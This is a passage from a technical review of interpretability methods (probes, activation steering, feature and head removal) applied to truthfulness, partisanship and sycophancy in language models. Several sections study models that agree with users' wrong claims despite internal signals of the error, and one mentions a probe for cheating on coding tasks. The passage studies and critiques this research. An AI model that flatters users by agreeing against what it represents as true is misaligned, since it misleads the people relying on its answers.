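Probes worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did. The best steering directions were closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

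The earlier noise-cancelling probe, with weights (1, −1), helps explain this. If later layers read only the first coordinate, which contains the signal, a push of length 1 along (1, 0) changes what they read by 1, but the same length of push along (1, −1) changes it by only 0.71. The rest of the push changes the coordinate the probe used to cancel noise. The mismatch was greater in the real models, with cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 between the direction at λ = τ and the difference of means.

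The exact optimum is less reliable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better than the difference of means, but this advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the probe and the steering test used the same texts. For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts made the direction at λ = τ steer 30% better than the difference of means, mainly because the difference of means became much weaker. Testing several directions is therefore safer than assuming that the difference of means always steers best.

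Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred difference of means kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. The comparisons cover only three models, and a share of an AUROC is not the same quantity as a share of a steering effect. Still, the results give a reason not to infer from a probe's transfer between two models that both use a concept in the same way.

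### Pushes beyond the natural range

A push can change the output through a mechanism that never operates in ordinary runs. Suppose a cue raises m, the activation's component along v, from 0 to 1, and the output responds only once m exceeds 10:

y = max(0, m − 10).

The cue has no effect through m, because y is 0 with or without the cue. A push of 80 gaps raises y to 70. The steering experiment would correctly show that the direction can change the output, but it would be wrong to infer that the cue works through that direction.

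Large pushes also weaken everything else in the activation, because transformers rescale activations before each layer uses them. If a push is perpendicular to h and ten times as long, rescaling shrinks the original contents to about a tenth of their former size. The output may then change because the model has lost information about the question.

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) gives an example with doses in natural units. Copies of Qwen3-32B were fine-tuned on synthetic documents that described AI users as helpful or exploitative toward other people. The models then played a trust game, in which a player decides how much of $10 to send to a partner who may return some of it. Models trained on the helpful descriptions generally sent more.

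The researchers asked whether emotion-related activity explained the difference. They combined several negative emotions into one direction, measured the gap between the two kinds of model along it, and steered at layers 22 to 24. Steering by up to four times that gap changed the amount sent by at most $0.13. The order of the two kinds of model reversed only at roughly 80 times the gap. Reporting only the strongest steering would have made negative emotion look like a powerful cause of distrust. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson caution that results obtained this far from natural values cannot isolate the cause.

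They found a similar pattern for personas. The direction separating the two kinds of model resembled directions for roles such as altruist and saboteur, with absolute cosines of up to 0.41, while the highest among many random directions would rarely exceed 0.05. Yet pushing along a combined persona direction by one or two gaps changed the amount sent by at most $0.09, compared with a natural difference of $1.66. The direction described the difference between the models well but explained very little of their behaviour.

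*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* also found that its effective vectors were much larger than natural changes in activation. When the researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, they found no evidence that its effect had quickly become self-sustaining. These results give further reason to doubt that a steered model is in the same condition as one that received the cue.

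### What success and failure can establish

Successful steering with good controls shows that a direction can change the output, but not that it is the only direction that can. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which vectors for doubtful or scrutinising personas achieved 68 to 98% of the sycophancy reduction of a purpose-built vector, although they were largely independent of that vector.

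Successful steering also does not show that the vector represents the concept it is named after. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly perpendicular to the features for the same concepts. This is not conclusive, because the autoencoders may have isolated some of those concepts badly. Zeng's vector was also misleadingly named, since it was meant to strengthen the system message but did not distinguish between roles.

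A failed steering attempt is even harder to interpret than a successful one. Genadi and colleagues could steer a model through its attention heads but not with residual-stream vectors. Buchan's vector had almost no effect at layer 24 of Llama, and in Mistral-7B the same method reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%. The word "usable" in the title *No Usable "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* is the right qualification, because failure shows only that the tested vectors did not work at the tested layers and doses. A failure at natural doses, like the one in *Social Priors*, is more informative than most. It suggests that a shift along that direction alone explains little, though the direction might still matter in combination with others.

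Nobody in these studies matched the size of the push to the shift produced by a particular social or structural cue. In Hu and Qu's experiment, for example, a researcher could measure how far the expert panel moves the activation along a speaker direction, add that amount to runs with the unattributed lines, and compare the increase in harmful revision with the panel's 12.9 points. A push of the same size along a repetition direction would serve as a structural control. Even if the speaker push reproduced the full 12.9 points, the panel might normally change the answer through a mechanism that doesn't depend on that direction.

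## Removing what the probe reads

Steering cannot show whether a model relies on a direction without intervention. Removing the direction tests this more directly. Researchers delete from the activations whatever the probe reads, let the model finish its answer, and count the answers that change. If a probe detects a panel of experts, and deleting its direction stops the model from switching to the experts' answer, the panel's effect seems to depend on that direction. If the model switches as often as before, either it didn't use the direction or the removal didn't work, and it can be hard to tell which.

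### Projecting out a direction

To remove one direction, researchers subtract the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (w·h)w/‖w‖².

For w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), w·h is 10 and ‖w‖² is 25, so the edit, called projecting out w, subtracts 0.4w and leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The score w·h′ is zero, as it is for any activation after w is projected out.

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can remove learned features instead:

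h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly it is active, and the sum runs over the chosen features. They can also switch off a whole component, such as an attention head, by setting its output to zero or to its average.

A removal has to meet two requirements before it can test whether a model uses a property. It has to be complete, and it has to leave unrelated information alone, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Decodability is Not Causality*. These requirements often conflict. In the earlier example of a noise-cancelling probe, the activation is (z + n, n), where z is the signal and n is noise, and the best probe is w = (1, −1). Projecting out w leaves

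h′ = (z/2 + n, z/2 + n).

The old probe now returns zero, but each coordinate still contains half of the signal, which a new probe would detect. Projecting out the new probe's direction, (1, 1), leaves (0, 0), which removes the signal but also n. The model may use n even if the researcher considers it noise.

Projecting out the difference of means, (1, 0), would have left (0, n), as the researcher wanted. This works in general against logistic probes because, as in the task-format study, it leaves the labels with the same average activation. But the difference of means also includes any confound. If the prompts with experts are longer, and length accounts for most of the vector, the projection removes mostly length and leaves most of the information about the experts. A direction can therefore detect a cue almost perfectly, and even steer the model, without being the right one to remove.

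Projection also sets the component to zero, which may not be its value without the cue. Suppose w has length 1 and w·h averages 5 without the experts and 6 with them. Projection lowers it by 6, although the experts contributed only 1. A better edit for questions about cues is

h′ = h − (w·h − m₀)w/‖w‖²,

where m₀ is the average of w·h on prompts without the cue. The change in the output then estimates how much of the experts' effect passes through the direction. The studies below mostly use zero.

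### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal to test whether a language model's predictions depend on grammatical properties that probes can decode. They studied BERT, an older model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it.

"Amnesic Probing" trained a linear probe for a property, projected the probe's directions out of BERT's activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. It then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, it removed the same number of random directions.

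| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
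| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that probes can decode but BERT doesn't seem to use. Probes found them far more often than guessing would, and removing them did no harm. But Elazar and colleagues removed them at the end of the network, and they suggest that BERT might use them earlier. The result also depends on the task. In this table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so the boundaries may matter slightly.

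At the other extreme, the result for grammatical relations is weak evidence about grammar. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions was nearly as destructive. In a further control, the researchers gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its word predictor. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the 45 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which means that the removal had destroyed other information too.

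Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with the property's importance (p = .871), but this is weak evidence because, with six properties, only a rank correlation of about 0.89 or more would have been significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure here, because the probe for names beats guessing by only 7 points and the one for 45 tags beats it by 76. Ranking the properties by this margin instead gives a correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word accuracy. However, the loss also follows the number of removed directions exactly, which makes any correlation hard to interpret. The experiment is good evidence that a decodable property can be unimportant for a task, but not that decodability and importance are unrelated.

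### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari and colleagues asked which parts of a probe's direction affect the output. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements with an instruction to answer incorrectly, and the model replied "True" or "False". A truth probe at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

The researchers used an SAE to express the activations as combinations of 16,384 features, then ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the alignment of each feature's direction with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and the other used the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the feature would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". The rankings had little in common. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

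The researchers then removed features that were high in both rankings ("shared"), features that were high only in the probe's ranking, and random ones. Removing shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the edits had not simply broken it.

The 27% comes from 54 shared features, and the gap between shared and probe-only features is smaller in the more careful comparisons. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shares were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. Another comparison removed 16 features of each kind:

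| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to reproduce the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features in the first row came from a procedure that tried to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible, taking into account how active each one was. The procedure used no information about the model's output, yet these features had the largest effect on it. So the features that produce the probe's score also drive the answers to some extent, and the weak set is weak partly because the alignment ranking ignores whether a feature is active. Tiwari and colleagues say this too. The title *Decodability is Not Causality* is rather stronger than the result, since projecting out the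 whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers.

Counting changed answers can understate an edit's effect. In one run of 800 statements, the unedited model answered "True" 710 times. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. An edit that pushed the model toward "True" could have changed at most 90 answers, however strong it was, so some of the probe-only features may have effects that the count misses. The average change in the model's preference for "True" over "False" would compare the sets better. The share of changed answers also depends on how many features the researchers remove. It peaked at 31% with 96 shared features removed and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the other way.

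The experiment tested one concept, truth, at one layer of one model. It doesn't show whether features for an expert or a majority would divide in the same way. Repeating it with a speaker probe would be fairly easy, since Gemma-2-9B was also one of the models in the medical experiments with a physician's wrong hint.

Anyone who removes SAE features to test a probe should first check that the SAE captures the probe's signal. When Tiwari and colleagues tested a probe for cheating on coding tasks in Qwen3-8B, the SAE's reconstruction of the activations accounted for only 26% of the probe's score. The rest came from the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. Removing 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the real activations. If the model's answers had also stayed the same, that would not have been evidence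 against the probe's direction, because the edit barely changed the activations along it.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces which features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the next token, and finds an even sharper separation. For toxicity in Gemma, removing the features that contributed only to the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time and left the probe's score almost the same.

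This is partly expected. One of their prompts quotes a toxic message in a report and continues with "The platform", where the model may predict "removed". A model can make that prediction without using every fact it represents about the quotation. The separation was also less clean for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the probe-only features changed 25% of tokens. In Llama, it had almost no effect on the probe's score, so the removal there hardly tested the concept. Palit and colleagues show that a concept can be present without affecting one particular token, but it might still affect a later one, such as the verdict in a reply that begins with several sentences of explanation.

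### Heads that hold back agreement

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) used removal on sycophancy itself. One set of prompts took the form "I believe the answer to 'q' is w. Am I correct?", where q was a question and w a right or wrong answer. A second set asked whether a bare statement was true or false. For each set, Pandey ranked the attention heads in each of twelve models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, by how much their output differed between right and wrong answers. The top heads for the two sets overlapped by 40 to 87%.

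Thirteen of Gemma-2-2B's 208 heads were at the top of both lists. Setting their output to zero raised the model's agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on the true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. Other heads with equally large output weights had a much smaller effect on the model's preference for agreeing. Pandey infers that these 13 heads carry a signal that the statement is wrong, and that a sycophantic model detects the error but agrees anyway.

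The first half of that inference is plausible. But both sets of prompts compare right with wrong answers, so the direction Pandey calls sycophancy separates prompts in which the user is wrong from prompts in which the user is right. That direction very likely has something in common with a direction for false statements. The shared heads seem to respond to what the prompt asserts, and the experiment does not separate this from a response to the user as a speaker.

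Another, simpler possible explanation for the 81% is that removing the heads just makes the model more inclined to say yes. Pandey found that one end of the shared direction in Gemma promotes words such as "none" and "nothing", and the other end promotes words such as "yes" and "agreed". Accuracy could still remain stable, because in a balanced true-or-false test, a model that says "true" more often gains on the true statements what it loses on the false ones. Measuring agreement with users who are right, and accuracy on true and false statements separately, would show whether this explanation is correct.

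The direction of the effect isn't consistent either. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong opinion before the edit, and zeroing its shared heads lowered that rate by 61 points. If the heads always warned the model that the user was wrong, removing them should not have made it disagree more. (Qwen's accuracy stayed at 50% on the factual questions, but 50% is guessing, so it had nothing to lose.)

Pandey also tested agreement with opinions that have no right answer, where the cause is closer to purely social. Many of the same heads ranked highly, but they wrote in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors (cosines below 0.14). Zeroing these heads in four models had small effects that differed in sign. The cause of agreement with such opinions therefore seems to lie mostly outside these heads.

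### Training that leaves the probe alone

Pandey then used direct preference optimisation to train two models to be less sycophantic. This method uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more likely than the rejected one. The preferred replies corrected users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right. A placebo version used the same prompts but shuffled which reply was preferred.

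| Model | Sycophancy before | After | Transfer AUROC before | After | After placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

The transfer AUROC measures how well a probe trained to tell right users from wrong ones can tell true statements from false ones. Sycophancy fell by 93% in Mistral and 46% in Gemma, and the AUROC stayed within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance.

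Pandey takes this to mean that training masks the circuit without removing it. But a model has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to correct wrong users and agree with right ones, so training may have left that information in place. This explanation fits the numbers equally well. The probe works about as well in a model that gives in to the user 28% of the time as in one that gives in 2% of the time, so we can infer very little from its success about how much a model's answers depend on the user.

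### One matrix or many heads

Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference of 2026, locates sycophancy somewhere else. It concerns a single weight matrix in one of the model's MLPs. Any matrix W can be written as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each term detects one input direction vᵢ and writes one output direction uᵢ with strength σᵢ. Noël reduced the strength of the dominant terms. In ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, this lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening them raised it by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, and Noël reports having predicted the failure from the matrix's strengths before trying the edit.

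Pandey's edit raised agreement in Gemma and Noël's lowered it, but the results are compatible. Some attention heads could push against a false claim while an MLP pushes toward agreement, and the model's answer would depend on which was stronger. The claim that one matrix mediates the behaviour is harder to reconcile with another of Pandey's experiments. In Qwen2.5-72B, removing any of several late MLPs greatly changed the preference for agreeing, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. That model is much larger than Noël's, so sycophancy may be less concentrated there.

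The larger worry about the matrix edit is that it may affect more than sycophancy, because the dominant terms account for the matrix's strongest effects on any prompt. A companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, acknowledges that aggressive compression makes the model lose some of its other abilities. The edit could also reduce sycophancy by weakening agreement in general, as Buchan's steering vector did. Even if it reduced sycophancy alone, it would locate the behaviour without identifying its cause. If the matrix passes on every reason to agree, editing it would give the same result whether the model agreed because of the user's status or because of the claim itself.

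### Two studies of one partisan direction

Two papers by the same political scientist show how much a conclusion about causation can depend on how the model's activations are edited. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed what the model wrote. Given the prompt "Medicare for All would", the model praised the policy after a push toward the Democratic side and called it "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push toward the Republican side.

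In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the same model with its base version, from before it was trained as an assistant. The base model's completions were often partisan, while the assistant's were balanced, although the assistant still had the partisan direction. Steering toward partisan positions changed the base model's text but not the assistant's. Tam concludes that the training severed the causal pathway from partisan structure to output.

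Both papers steer the same assistant model at the same layer, so a difference between models cannot explain the clash. A difference in method probably does:

- *The Amplifying Mirror* pushed along the whole probe direction. The published texts in *The Neutral Mask* come from pushes along single SAE features, such as one for attacks on President Biden. The strongest of these moved the model's partisan score by 1.46, about an eighth as much as a push of the same nominal strength along the whole direction (12.00). Steering with the whole direction was a control condition, but the paper reports only its effect on the score, not the resulting text.
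- The policy features never became active in the assistant on any of 84 prompts. Adding one produces an activation that the model doesn't normally have, and later layers might not respond to it.
- The prompts may have had different formats. In *The Amplifying Mirror* the assistant continues the sentence, in one case with an invented newspaper byline. In *The Neutral Mask* it starts afresh and explains that Medicare for All is a proposed reform. This looks like the difference between plain text and a prompt with chat-role tags. If so, a structural cue decides whether the partisan direction affects the text.

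The third explanation is a guess from the published outputs, but running both edits in both formats would easily test it. Either way, "severed" is too strong, because *The Neutral Mask* itself cites the earlier success with the whole direction as evidence that partisan output can return, which could not happen if the pathway were severed.

Neither paper provides good evidence that the model uses the direction when it runs unedited. *The Neutral Mask* removes nothing, while *The Amplifying Mirror* projects the direction out, with mixed results. A sentence about Bernie Sanders became a neutral biography, but the model still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care", and its text on repealing Obamacare still leaned left. The published examples include no unedited completions, so readers can't tell what the removal changed.

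Tam offers three explanations for the remaining lean: bias spread through the model's weights, partisan information in other directions, and later layers that rebuild the signal. A fourth possible explanation, based on the numbers in *The Neutral Mask*, is that projection itself pushes the model to the left on these prompts. Projection moves the assistant's average score on the 84 prompts from 0.169 to zero, the neutral point for tweets by members of Congress. That shift toward the Democratic side is as large as the whole gap between the average Democratic and Republican tweets (0.166).

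### When a removal changes nothing

Removing information can leave the output unchanged even when the model uses that information, so a null result doesn't prove that the information is unused. Sometimes it is unused, as is probably the case for phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer.

The removal may have been incomplete, as with the probe (1, −1). Linear methods also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. For example, suppose two coordinates have the same sign when a cue is present and opposite signs when it is absent. Each coordinate can then average zero whether or not the cue is present, so projection has nothing to remove, but an MLP could still compute whether the cue is present.

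When a prompt contains a social cue, the erased information can also return from earlier tokens. Suppose a researcher erases the probe's direction for the experts from the last token's activation at layer 12. The words "Expert 1" are still in the prompt, and the activations at those tokens are unchanged. An attention head at layer 13 can copy the information from them to the last token again. To prevent this, the researcher has to erase the direction at every token and in every later layer, which increases the side effects.

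Backup paths are another possibility. Let m and k be two components that each rise from 0 to 1 when the prompt contains the experts, and let the output be

y = min(1, m + k).

With the experts, y is 1, and it stays at 1 if the researcher removes either component alone. It falls to 0 only if the researcher removes both. Testing the components one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither affects y.

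Self-repair is subtler, because the second component does nothing in an ordinary run. Suppose m is 1 and a later layer adds k = 1 − m, making up whatever is missing. Normally k is 0 and m produces the whole output. When the researcher removes m, k becomes 1 and the output stays the same. The researcher can conclude that the model can do without m, but not that m had no part in the original answer.

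Pandey uses this kind of redundancy, citing work on self-repair, to explain a failed intervention in Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing 57 shared heads with their average output changed sycophancy by 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. The explanation is reasonable, since projecting out the sycophancy direction did have an effect (10.5 points). But it makes the circuit hypothesis hard to refute, because a negative result can be attributed to backups. The confidence interval is also wide enough to be compatible with a substantial effect in either direction. Removing the shared heads together with the suspected backups would test the explanation directly.

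Finally, counting changed answers may be too coarse a measure. A removal can substantially weaken a confident model's preference for the experts' answer without changing the model's answer. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, no answers changed in two of the twelve categories of statement, which they attribute to the model's confidence in those categories.

A null result carries more weight if the researcher has ruled out these possibilities. The first check is to train new probes, both linear and nonlinear, on the edited activations and those at later layers to see whether the information survived or came back. The second is to apply the same kind of edit to a cue whose removal should change the output. If erasing a direction for the claim "the answer is B" stops the model from switching, but erasing a direction for the speakers in the same way does not, a flaw in the method is a much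 less likely explanation for the second result.
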